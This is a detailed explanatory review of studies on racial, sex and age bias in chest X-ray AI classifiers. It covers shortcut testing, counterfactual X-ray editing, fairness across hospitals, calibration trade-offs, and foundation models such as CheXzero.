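Brown and colleagues attach two prediction layers to one encoder, one for the disease and one for a patient characteristic such as age or race. During training, each layer sends the encoder a correction (a gradient) that would reduce that layer's errors. The researchers multiply the second correction by a factor λ:

correction to the encoder = correction from the disease layer + λ × correction from the race layer

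When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary disease model. A positive λ makes the encoder learn features that help predict race, while a negative λ, known as gradient reversal, makes it learn features from which race is harder to predict. The researchers try 25 values of λ and train five networks with each, then freeze every encoder and use a probe to measure how much race it encodes.

Finally, they check whether the models that encode more of the characteristic also have more unequal error rates. They measure this with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. If a model's errors have nothing to do with the racial information it encodes, changing how much it encodes should not systematically change the gap in error rates.

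They checked the test on age and effusion in the NIH dataset, where they could control the link between the two. They made a biased version of the training data by dropping mostly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, and a balanced version in which patients with and without effusion had roughly matching ages. A positive correlation in the table means that networks that encode more information about age are less fair.

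| Training data | Age difference between patients with and without effusion | Average disease AUROC | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.883 | −0.12 (not significant) |

The test found a strong shortcut when the researchers had planted one and none when they had removed the link between age and disease. The experiment gives the clearest evidence that a probe alone can't show whether a model uses a shortcut. Among networks that encoded age about equally well, the odds of a positive prediction for patients of the same disease status changed by 47% per decade of age after training on the biased data, but by 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

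The test can also indicate that a model is not using a characteristic as a shortcut. In a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, acne was strongly linked to age, the model encoded age, and its error rates differed by age. But changing how much age the model encoded did not significantly affect these differences (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues considered other explanations, such as acne looking different in older patients.

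### The result for race

For race, the researchers trained models to detect cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) in the Stanford images and compared Black with White patients. They measured unfairness by equalized odds, which compares the two groups' sensitivity and false positive rates. Across 123 models tested on 3,818 patients, the correlation between how strongly a model encoded race and how unfair it was was 0.469 (p < 0.001). Some models were fairer than the ordinary disease model and had an equally good AUROC.

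This is stronger evidence than a correlation across models built in different ways, such as the thousands compared in a later study, because such models may differ in many respects that affect both race encoding and fairness. Here the researchers changed only λ between training runs, so something that λ changed must have affected the error rates.

The change in diagnosis may not be due to race itself. Features that help predict race also carry information about age, build and the X-ray view, so gradient reversal may weaken that information too. View is a particular concern for cardiomegaly, because the heart looks larger in an AP image. If Black and White patients differ in how often they have AP images, a network trained to encode more race information may also get better at recognizing the view, and then estimate heart size differently. The method measures how much race information the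 encoder retains, but does not show which of the related features changed the diagnosis.

The correlation also does not show how much the ordinary model relies on race. It includes networks trained to encode far more racial information than they otherwise would, and it could arise if adding that information made models less fair while removing it had no effect. The fairer alternatives suggest that the ordinary model could be made fairer, but among 125 models a few will look fairer by chance. Brown and colleagues state that their method detects a shortcut without measuring its strength. The correlation also does not show whether Black or White patients bear the extra errors, because equalized odds measures the size of the gap between groups but not its direction.

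The number of Black patients with the disease is probably small. In the Stanford sample of Glocker and colleagues, about 8% of the images from Black and White patients come from Black patients. At that rate, around 310 of the 3,818 people tested here would be Black. If one in eight of them had an enlarged heart, the estimate of sensitivity for Black patients would be based on about 40 people, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. Training more networks does not reduce this error, because every network is tested on the same patients. The small p-value makes it unlikely that the correlation comes from chance variation in training, but it gives little evidence about whether the correlation would hold in a different group of patients.

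It is a separate question whether the effect should be called a shortcut. Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as a use of the characteristic that affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and they treat race as a social construct whose link to disease is spurious. But AUROC changes little when a model uses race as a base rate, as with effusion in Boston. Finding fairer models with the same AUROC therefore doesn't show that the racial information was useless for estimating a patient's risk. A developer could still give up that information with little loss of AUROC, which may matter more in practice.

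The result covers one finding, one hospital and two race groups. It does not contradict Glocker and colleagues, who did not find strong evidence of race use, because they examined effusion and No Finding and mostly used methods that did not change the encoder.

### Redrawing an X-ray

Shortcut testing produces new models, so it does not show whether a finished classifier would have diagnosed a particular patient differently if one characteristic, such as race, had been different. Researchers can test this with counterfactual images. A generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images, redraws the patient's X-ray with that characteristic changed, and the classifier scores both versions.

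De Sousa Ribeiro, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models*, built such an editor for the Boston X-rays, using only images labeled either No Finding or pleural effusion. They treat an image x as the product of four recorded characteristics and a code z, which stands for everything else about the patient and the picture:

x = g(race, sex, age, disease, z)

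The editor works in three steps. It infers z from the real image and the patient's records, replaces the entry for race, and runs g again with the same z. To see what the edit changed, the researchers subtract a version redrawn with the original race, because redrawing alone loses some detail. An audit of a classifier f would make the same comparison:

effect of the edit = f(g(new race, sex, age, disease, z)) − f(g(recorded race, sex, age, disease, z))

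No real X-ray can show the same patient with another race, so researchers have to check the edited images indirectly. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used networks that predict each characteristic from an image, so a race edit counted as successful if the race predictor detected the new race. At first the editing model largely failed to change race, and the predictor's AUROC for the new race was only about 0.58. They then trained the editing model further so that the predictors would detect the requested characteristics, which raised the AUROC to 0.87.

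The disease predictor had an AUROC of 0.97 on images edited to change the patient's sex but 0.87 on images edited to change race. The two figures should be about equal if each edit changed only the intended characteristic, so the gap is a reason for caution. Either the race edits blurred the signs of fluid or the sex edits exaggerated them.

### When the edit changes the disease too

Exaggeration turned out to be a general problem. In *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation* (2024), Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues traced it to the extra training. Suppose a patient has a small effusion and the disease predictor gives it a probability of 65%. The editor should change only the race, but its training rewards images that make the predictor confident about every label. It therefore draws more fluid, pushing the 65% toward 100%, and likewise makes a healthy patient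 look healthier.

The remedy is to train the editor to preserve the predictor's original output of 65% for anything the editor is not meant to change. The table shows AUROCs on Boston images edited to change race.

| Images | Race predictor | Disease predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.938 | 0.942 |
| Race edited, no extra training | 0.689 | 0.942 |
| Race edited, trained toward the labels | 0.990 | 0.964 |
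| Race edited, trained toward the original probabilities | 0.987 | 0.943 |

With the second kind of editor (third row), an audit could attribute a change in score to race when extra fluid in the image caused it. The new training removes nearly all of the rise in disease AUROC. But the race predictor still performs better on the edited images than on real ones, so the edits exaggerate the visual differences between race groups. A classifier might respond more strongly to these exaggerated differences than to those between real patients.

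The remedy could also hide the effect an audit is meant to detect. Suppose the disease predictor relies on race and scores Black patients' effusions 5 points too low. An editor trained to keep the predictor's score constant will learn to draw slightly more fluid whenever it changes a patient's race from White to Black. A classifier with the same bias would then give both versions of the image the same score and pass the audit. The AUROCs in the table would not reveal this bias. An audit would need an editor trained without such a predictor, or radiologists to confirm that the amount of fluid stayed the same.

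Amplification also occurs in editors that use diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. A setting called guidance controls how closely the image follows its instructions. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that raising guidance to make an effusion edit more visible also strengthened the signs of race and sex. It proposes applying strong guidance only to the characteristic being changed. For edits of sex on the Boston images, this reduced the unintended change in AUROC from 10.7 points to 0.6. With the method of Xia and colleagues, the unintended change was 5.7 points.

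### Disease predictions after a change of race

In *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025) used race edits to audit disease classifiers. They trained ten network designs on the Stanford images and on the Boston images, saving each at ten points in training, which gave 100 classifiers per dataset. They then used their image editor to redraw test images as Asian, Black and White, and used a paired t-test to check whether each classifier's yes-or-no predictions for five findings changed systematically.

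They grouped the classifiers by stability, roughly the share of cases in which changing the race in the image left the prediction the same. Among classifiers with a stability below 0.8, the test detected a dependence on race 96.3% of the time at Stanford and 95.7% in Boston. Among the more stable ones, the rates were 15.3% and 14.7%. All the pleural effusion classifiers at both hospitals were in the less stable range. If that means below 0.8, changing the race in the image changed the effusion prediction in more than a fifth of cases.

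Taken at face value, this is direct evidence of dependence on race, for the finding with the most persistent gap in the work of Glocker and colleagues. However, the main results are detection rates, which don't measure how far the disease scores moved or in which direction, so they can't show whether Black patients' effusions would score higher if the same images were redrawn as White.

The high detection rates are also weaker evidence for the test than they seem, because stability is measured on the same edited images that the test uses. If the editor accidentally erases fluid, a classifier that ignores race will look unstable, and the test will flag it too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only a proxy. In simulated data, where they knew which models were biased, the test caught 96.1% of biased models but also flagged 22.0% of nearly unbiased ones.

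The editor can be expected to change disease along with race because it receives only race and a code from which training has removed racial information. The editor of De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, by contrast, receives the disease label as a separate input. Suppose the editor draws 100 such codes twice, once as White and once as Black. If it reproduces the effusion rates in the Boston data, about 27 of the White versions and 16 of the Black versions will show an effusion, so at least 11 codes must produce an effusion only in the White version. A perfect classifier that ignores race would change its diagnosis for those 11, and the test would count it as biased.

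The published checks on the edited images do not show whether signs of disease, such as an effusion or an enlarged heart, survived the edit. A race classifier classified 89% to 94% of the edited images as the intended race. Another network could barely distinguish edited images from real ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.58 when the race had changed, but that check used only healthy patients. Ma and colleagues recommend that radiologists examine the images for anatomical correctness.

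### An audit with a known answer

A better way to judge such an audit is to run it on classifiers whose bias is known. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, using an editor called RadCF, but for the X-ray view instead of race. They trained ten effusion classifiers, each on data with a stronger artificial link between view and effusion than the last, then switched the view in test images from AP to PA or the reverse.

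The share of effusion predictions that changed on counterfactual images rose from 11% with no artificial link to 47% with the strongest. AUROC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so counterfactual images can reveal a shortcut that is hard to detect with a standard accuracy test.

The 11% is just as informative, because it is the share of diagnoses that change even when nobody has planted a shortcut. Some of those changes probably come from flaws in the edits. After RadCF changed the view, a separate network found the original effusion status in only 73% of images, although some of the mismatches may be that network's own mistakes. A race audit would need a similar baseline before anyone could interpret a change in diagnosis for a fifth of patients. Xing and colleagues do not provide that baseline, because RadCF edits sex, age, view and effusion but not race.

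### Whether "the same X-ray with another race" makes sense

Even a flawless image editor would need a definition of what to change, and race is a social category. If a clerk corrects the race recorded in a patient's file, the X-ray stays the same. If changing race means changing only that record, the edited image should be identical to the original, and every image classifier passes the test.

If the patient had instead lived their whole life as a member of another race group, their income, neighborhood, work and medical care might have been different, and their lungs might have been too. There is then no reason to hold the disease constant, and it makes little sense to call the result the same X-ray.

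Image-editing models produce an image with features typical of another race group in a particular dataset. Ma and colleagues call their edit a "hypothetical and purely computational manipulation." Xing and colleagues describe edits of age and sex as questions about appearance and acknowledge their ethical limitations. Researchers can test whether editing race in this way changes a disease prediction, but the answer depends on which features count as racial. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a race classifier scored images as more "Black" as the bones became denser and more conspicuous. An editing model trained on hospital data may also learn differences in framing, view or medical devices.

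If bedside images are more common among White patients, an image editor may make a Black patient's X-ray look more like a bedside image when it changes the race to White. A classifier that responds only to the view would then appear to depend on race. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that imaging conditions are independent of race, but Lotter's work on acquisition makes that assumption doubtful. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues warn that any conclusions are "strictly dependent on the correctness of the assumed SCM," the structural causal model that specifies which variables influence which.

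The images are still useful despite this objection. A classifier should not change an effusion diagnosis because the ribs look brighter, whether or not anyone considers bright ribs a racial feature. Editing the ribs, the framing or the ports one at a time would test that directly, and radiologists could check each edit without deciding what a person of another race would look like. Shortcut testing and methods that subtract race from a model's features also avoid the problem, because they need only the patient's recorded race and no generated images.

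## A comparison of 3,456 models within and across hospitals

Brown and colleagues varied how much racial information a model encodes for one finding at one hospital. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied many more models in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They asked whether models that encode more about patients also have larger error gaps, and whether a model that is fair at one hospital stays fair at others. Two of the authors had worked on the 2021 underdiagnosis study, and a third, Judy Gichoya, led the 2022 study of race detection.

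The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on the Boston images, each to predict one of four labels: No Finding, effusion, pneumothorax or an enlarged heart. They paired each label with each of four patient attributes: age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For each of the 16 pairs, they trained 216 networks, one for every combination of six training algorithms, 12 groups of technical settings and three random starting points, for a total of 3,456.

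They compared White with Black patients for race, and White men with Black women for the combined attribute. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the underdiagnosis rate for No Finding, and in the share of missed cases for the three diseases.

### Stronger encoding, larger gaps

For each network, Yang and colleagues measured how well a probe could predict the attribute from the network's features, and compared this with the size of the network's gap. In all five pairs below, gaps were larger in networks where the probe predicted the attribute better.

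| Label | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

They left out networks whose AUROC for disease was below 0.7. When they trained networks on 14 labels at once, the correlation was positive for every combination of label and attribute.

The evidence on race is weaker than one might expect from the number of models. Only the correlation of 0.71 concerns race alone, because sex could account for some of the difference between White men and Black women. The published p-value for that correlation (6.4 × 10⁻⁶) also implies only about 30 data points, which would fit the 36 networks that one algorithm produces for each pair, minus the excluded ones. With 30 networks, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.47 to 0.85, and networks that share settings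 are not fully independent.

### From correlation to shortcut

According to the abstract, the study confirms that medical imaging AI "leverages demographic shortcuts." The claim is more qualified in the main text, which notes that a model may encode an attribute without using it. In the MIT News article *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Anne Trafton writes that the models "may be using" such shortcuts.

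The caution is justified, because the training settings could affect both encoding and the gap. Yang and colleagues varied general settings such as the learning rate, which can change everything a network learns, whereas Brown and colleagues changed only λ. A network that keeps more detail may encode race more strongly, but it may also encode age and the X-ray view more strongly, and either of these can produce a race gap on its own. Race encoding and the race gap would then rise together even if the network did not use race.

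The settings can also change the gap by changing the decision threshold, which the researchers chose to maximize the F1 score. Suppose a network scores Black patients' effusions 0.35 standard deviations too low. The gap is 5 percentage points if the network detects 95% of White patients' effusions, but 14 points if it detects 50%. Two networks could therefore depend equally on race and have very different gaps.

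Differences in prevalence also make the results harder to interpret. The study's preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), lists an effusion label for 24.0% of White patients' images in Boston and 13.4% of Black patients'. A network that learns to predict these labels more accurately may also learn that difference, so its encoding of race and its gap between groups could both grow. Its predictions would then depend on race or something correlated with it, but this would not necessarily be harmful if the difference in prevalence reflects real disease.

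Yang and colleagues balanced the test set by age, race and disease prevalence. This reduced the race gap for No Finding, as it had for Glocker and colleagues, but significant gaps remained for other combinations. Those gaps could still come from unequal prevalence in the training data, because balancing the test set doesn't change what a network learned in training.

Two studies from 2026 also weaken the case that encoding race causes the gaps. Kim and colleagues found that the models whose predictions depended most on race did not have the largest race gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues found race differences in false positive rates even with a randomly initialized encoder.

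### Retraining for equal errors

Ordinary training minimizes the average error over all images. White patients supply 61% of the Boston images and Black patients 16%, so errors on White patients count about four times as much in total. Resampling corrects this by showing the network images from each group equally often.

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) instead concentrates on whichever group the network currently handles worst. After each batch of images, the software calculates the loss, a measure of error, for each group and updates the group's weight:

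new weight = old weight × e^(η × loss)

It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The constant η controls how quickly they change. If two groups start at 0.5 and have losses of 0.6 and 0.4, then with η = 1 their new weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The next update counts errors in the first group more heavily, and the process repeats.

Adversarial removal uses gradient reversal, which Brown and colleagues used for negative values of λ, to make the patient's group harder to predict from the features. A variant does this separately for patients with and without the finding, which lets the encoder keep differences that come only from how common the disease is in each group. The two remaining algorithms, ordinary training and a method that averages a network's weights over the course of training, are not designed to reduce differences between groups.

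The remedies worked most clearly for age. The rate at which ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some networks trained with GroupDRO or adversarial removal closed this gap while keeping a similar AUROC. Yang and colleagues report that the remedies also worked for other combinations of disease and attribute.

These are best cases, because the researchers highlighted the networks with the smallest gap at each level of AUROC. Choosing the best of many networks on one set of images favors those that did well partly by chance. The Boston test set has about 1,100 images of Black patients with an effusion, so the measured race gap for effusion has a margin of error of at least 2.5 percentage points.

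The results seem to contradict those of Zhang and colleagues, who in 2022 equalized error rates only by making their models worse for every group, but the two studies used different standards. Zhang and colleagues aimed for equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates, while Yang and colleagues judged each model by one type of error in two groups. Shifts in a group's scores don't affect AUROC, so it can fail to reflect the resulting change in the other type of error. Yang and colleagues did find that fairer No Finding models had lower F1 scores and lower average precision.

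### Why equal errors conflict with calibration

For No Finding, models with a smaller gap in underdiagnosis between Black and White patients tended to have a larger gap in calibration error (correlation −0.64), meaning that their predicted probabilities were less equally reliable for the two groups.

Some conflict is unavoidable when prevalence differs. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for any method of assigning probabilities. Let p be the share of a group's images with a label, s₁ the average score of the images with it and s₀ the average score of the rest. If the scores are calibrated, their overall average must equal p:

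p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p, and therefore s₀ = p / (1 − p) × (1 − s₁)

In Boston, 34.6% of White patients' images and 44.3% of Black patients' images are labeled No Finding. If a model's average No Finding score in each group matches these rates, and healthy patients in both groups average 0.70, then sick White patients must average 0.16 and sick Black patients 0.24. Lowering the 0.24 to 0.16 would reduce the average for all Black patients to 0.40, below the 44.3% of their images that carry the label. A model can match the rates and give both groups the same averages for healthy and sick patients only if the rates are equal or its predictions are perfect.

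The theorem concerns average scores, so its limits don't fully apply once a hospital turns scores into yes-or-no decisions. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, showed that calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates. But making error rates equal generally requires some decisions to differ from the most accurate ones.

### When removal goes too far

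Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that removing all information about a group can itself create unequal errors. To illustrate this with the Boston effusion rates, suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.90 in both groups, and at the shared threshold it detects 70% of White patients' effusions with a false positive rate of 10%. It then calls 24% of White patients' images positive. The table shows calculated results for Black patients under three assumptions, with scores that follow bell curves of equal width.

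| How the model treats race | Images called positive | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses race fully as a base rate | 11% | 55% | 5% |
| Gives the same score for the same signs | 18% | 70% | 10% |
| Has features that reveal nothing about race | 24% | 79% | 16% |

The middle row is what people usually mean by a model that ignores race. Its features still contain a little information about race, because effusions are less common among the Black patients. To remove that information, the model must label the same share of both groups positive, which here means giving Black patients higher scores for the same signs.

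This may explain why adversarial removal narrowed gaps in practice. If a model uses race as a base rate, weakening its racial information moves it from the first row toward the second, and only more thorough removal would move it toward the third. Parikh and colleagues similarly suggest that earlier methods showed benefits because they did not fully remove the information.

Their own X-ray experiments, on sex instead of race, fit this account. They discarded half of the Stanford images of women with edema (fluid in the lungs) so that prevalence would differ between men and women, then trained models on the rest. The strongest removal of information about sex lowered a probe's AUROC for sex from 0.98 to 0.62 and cut the gap in error rates between men and women from 0.10 to 0.05. Removing this information separately among patients with and without edema cut the gap to 0.02. Either way, the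 AUROC for edema fell by only 0.01, but calibration became much less equal between men and women. The harm to error rates that the theory predicts appeared more clearly outside medical imaging, where the gap grew from 0.05 to 0.31 in one dataset of tabular records.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examines when removing race information from a model can improve accuracy. The proof assumes that a well-trained model encodes race only if race helps predict the training labels. If the test data have the same pattern, race helps there too, so discarding it loses useful information. Removing race information that the model encoded can therefore be harmless only if the training and test data differ.

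Real networks do not satisfy that assumption, as Glocker and colleagues showed by probing an encoder trained only on everyday photographs. Removing racial information that did not come from disease training might do no harm.

Jones and colleagues nevertheless found results that agree with the theory. They trained 660 networks on combinations of medical images and patient attributes, including race in the Boston and Stanford X-rays. When the training and test data came from the same source, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same in both groups. They then deliberately biased the training data and tested on unaltered data. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group only when the bias had changed how that group's images looked and the group was easy to detect. It helped little when the bias came from differences in prevalence or from false labels. So if hospital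 reports omit more disease in Black patients, removing race from the features is unlikely to correct the resulting errors.

### From Boston to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on five outside datasets: CheXpert from Stanford, two from the National Institutes of Health, PadChest from Spain and VinDr from Vietnam. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness transferred much less reliably. In 5 of the 16 pairs of label and attribute, networks with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more pairs, the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but below 0.5. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for effusion and age to −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race.

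Apart from Boston's, only the Stanford dataset records race, so all eight pairs that involve race compare Boston with Stanford. The results from Spain and Vietnam concern only age and sex. Some of the Boston results are also uncertain. At the prevalence reported in the preprint, the Boston test set has only about 75 images of Black women with a pneumothorax, so their rate of missed cases has a margin of error of around 10 percentage points.

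Because prevalence differs between hospitals, a correction that closes a racial gap at one can widen it at another. Suppose an ordinary model misses effusions more often in Black than in White patients, by 6 percentage points in Boston and 2 at Stanford. If retraining raises sensitivity for Black patients by 6 points at both hospitals, it closes the Boston gap but leaves a 4-point gap against White patients at Stanford, twice the original size. The racial difference in the prevalence of enlarged hearts varies even more. In Boston, 17.6% of Black patients' images and 15.5% of White patients' carry the label, compared with 19.6% and 11.5% at Stanford. For this label and race, Yang and colleagues found that the networks with the best balance of fairness and AUROC in Boston often did not have the best balance elsewhere.

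A gap can also appear when moving a model to a new hospital changes its error rate more for one group than for another. One model trained at Stanford to predict No Finding had almost no gap between men and women there, but a 3.2-point gap in Boston. Its underdiagnosis rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

Developers usually have to choose a model before seeing data from the hospital that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways to choose a model using only Boston data, limiting the choice to models whose AUROC was close to the best ordinary model's. On average, choosing the model that encoded the attribute least led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the algorithms, adversarial removal had the smallest average gap at the outside hospitals. Trafton describes its advantage over methods such as GroupDRO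 as slight.

The p-value for choosing the least-encoding network, about 10⁻⁹³, greatly overstates the evidence. The comparison covers 42 combinations of dataset, label and attribute, too few to produce such a small number. The p-value comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples for each method, and more resamples would shrink it further without adding any patients or hospitals. Judging by the datasets' contents, only 8 of the 42 combinations involve race, all at Stanford. Choosing the least-encoding network is a reasonable rule of thumb for fairness in general, but it has little direct support for race. Its success would not show that race encoding caused the gaps, since such a network may encode less information overall.

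Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) report better transfer between the same two hospitals in a later study, *From Detection to Mitigation*. They kept a trained encoder and replaced its final layer with a set of decision trees. Combining this change with active learning, which selects especially informative or underrepresented images for training, reduced differences by race, sex and age the most in both the Stanford and Boston data.

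They compared the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on prevalence, rather than error rates. For an enlarged heart at Stanford, for example, random guessing would score about 0.18 for Black patients and 0.12 for White patients. A smaller difference on this measure does not necessarily mean more equal rates of missed disease, so the result does not contradict the transfer failures that Yang and colleagues found.

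Haoran Zhang, a lead author of the 2024 study, told Trafton that hospitals should test outside models on their own patients and train their own models if they have enough data. Such a test needs many patients from each group. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points for Black patients, a hospital would need about 250 effusion cases among them. At Boston's effusion rate, that would take roughly 1,800 images of Black patients.

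## Google's chest X-ray model, CheXzero and models told the patient's race

A hospital with too few X-rays to train its own classifier can start from a foundation model, an encoder trained once on a very large collection of images and reused for many diagnoses. The hospital keeps the encoder fixed and trains only a small classifier on its features, which takes little data. With Google's chest X-ray model, 45 X-rays were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.95 for tuberculosis. But every classifier built this way inherits any racial information in the encoder's features and any weakness in how they represent one group's images.

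### Google's model and an ordinary classifier

Google's developers trained their encoder on everyday photographs and then on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States, using labels from reports to teach it to separate normal from abnormal images. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined it with 127,118 Stanford X-rays from 42,884 patients. They could not retrain the encoder because Google did not share it, but they could send in images and receive the features. They built three classifiers on those features, one with a single layer and two with three and five hidden layers. They compared these with the DenseNet-121 from their other 2023 study, whose encoder they had trained on Stanford images.

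They first repeated that study's PCA test, which checks whether patient groups differ along the axes on which the features vary most. They compared each pair of race groups, and men with women, on each of the first three axes. Ten of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference in Google's model, against four in the ordinary classifier. Half of that gap comes from the comparisons between men and women. Among the nine race comparisons, seven were significant in Google's model and four in the ordinary classifier.

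The first axis matters most because images with effusion and images labeled No Finding also differ along it. Black and White patients differed along this axis in Google's model (p = 0.0003) but not detectably in the ordinary classifier (p = 0.40). Race and disease therefore overlap more in Google's features, although a p-value does not show how large the overlap is or whether a classifier uses it.

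Glocker and colleagues measured diagnostic performance with Youden's J, which is the sensitivity minus the false positive rate. They set the thresholds and matched the test patients as in their other study. For effusion, J was 10.7% to 11.6% lower in relative terms for Black patients than the average across all subgroups. The ordinary classifier had smaller differences. Its matched Stanford results give a J of 0.54 for Black patients, about 5% lower than the 0.57 for White patients.

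The 11% drop means that the classifiers were worse at distinguishing Black patients with effusions from those without. A model that used race only as a base rate would not produce this drop, because its sensitivity and false positive rate for Black patients would fall together. The rates calculated earlier for a Stanford model that fully used race, a sensitivity of 71% and a false positive rate of 15%, give a J of 0.56.

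More than 700,000 of the X-rays used to train the encoder came from India, which Glocker and colleagues suggest may contribute to the gap. All three classifiers had nearly the same shortfall, so it probably comes from the features or the test data, not the layers on top. But the comparison with DenseNet-121 changes several things at once, because the two encoders differ in design and training images, and only one could adapt to Stanford's X-rays. The classifiers built on Google's model were also less accurate overall, and much less accurate at detecting an enlarged heart.

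Glocker and colleagues conclude that the model may be unsafe for clinical use. In AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray model analysis reveals race and sex bias*, Glocker says that a larger dataset does not by itself make a model better or fairer.

### CheXzero and radiologists

CheXzero learned from Boston X-rays and their reports, without disease labels. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training adjusts both so that an X-ray's features resemble those of its own report more than those of other reports. To make a diagnosis, software compares the image with two sentences, such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia." If the similarities are a and b, the probability of pneumonia is

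p = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trains a prediction layer for pneumonia. Label bias remains even without labels, since a disease that radiologists omit from their reports is also missing from this training.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compares CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 Stanford images, using other radiologists' readings as the correct answers. Its first author, Yuzhe Yang, also led the study of 3,456 models. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.94 for effusion and 0.92 for both lung opacity and a widened mediastinum. For all three findings, though, its rate of missed cases differed more between groups, including Black and White patients, than the radiologists' did. The contrast was especially large for Black women and White men.

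When CheXzero is compared with the radiologists on widened mediastinum, the p-values are about 10⁻⁹² for race and 10⁻²⁰⁶ for race and sex combined. As in the study of 3,456 models, these values are so small because they come from comparing random resamples, and they greatly overstate the evidence. Only about 5% of Stanford's images, or roughly 36 of the 666, are of Black patients. If a third of those show an effusion, the estimate for Black patients rests on 12 cases, and one more missed case would raise their miss rate by eight percentage points. The estimate for Black women would rest on about six cases.

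The design also favors the radiologists in two ways. The researchers averaged the three radiologists' results, which smooths out chance errors that remain in a single model's results. And because radiologists supplied the correct answers, any disease that radiologists generally overlook in Black patients would not count against them. The 2024 preprint of *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* notes that the radiologists also showed some bias. The comparison suggests CheXzero has a larger race gap than the radiologists but gives little idea of how much larger.

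The Boston data include far more Black patients, with 55,611 images. In these data, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rate on No Finding was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and higher still for Black women. As in the 2021 study, the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis. The researchers did not match patients by age. Learning from reports rather than labels did not clearly narrow or widen the gaps. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a DenseNet of similar accuracy in Boston, but generally larger ones on data from other hospitals.

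The researchers also tested how well CheXzero and radiologists could identify patients' demographics from the image alone, using 480 Boston X-rays balanced by race, sex and age. A probe on CheXzero's features identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78 and Black women with 0.83. Three chest radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, did only slightly better than chance on race. They did fairly well on sex and much worse on age. The probe was trained on race labels, while the radiologists had no practice at the task, so the test shows only what radiologists notice without training.

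The paper suggests that this encoding might cause the underdiagnosis. However, Glocker and colleagues also got 0.78 for Black patients when they probed a network trained only on everyday photographs. The match may be partly coincidence because the samples differ, but the figure is not evidence that CheXzero learned about race from X-rays or reports. Subtracting race from CheXzero's features would test more directly whether its diagnoses use race.

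### Stronger encoding without larger gaps

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested CheXzero and five other image-text models on 8,950 images from Boston. Accuracy differed clearly by age, but mostly only slightly by race. The exception was Asian patients, whose results were often much better or much worse than those of other groups, probably because few of them had each disease.

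The table shows each model's average AUROC for six diseases, and for race predicted by two kinds of probe. The linear probe adds up weighted features, while the other has a hidden layer that can also detect combinations of them.

| Model | Disease | Race, linear probe | Race, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| CheXzero | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
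| BioViL-T | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| BioViL | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| CXR-CLIP | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

CXR-CLIP barely detected disease but encoded race about as strongly as any of the other models, so encoding race well doesn't mean a model can use it to diagnose well. PCA plots showed no clear pattern by race, even for models whose features predicted it, which confirms the weakness of the visual method in Glocker and colleagues' earlier study. Sourget and colleagues also found signs that the models use chest drains as a shortcut, since five of the six detected a collapsed lung better when the patient had a drain.

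The small race differences do not contradict the CheXzero results, because Sourget and colleagues did not compare error rates at a shared threshold.

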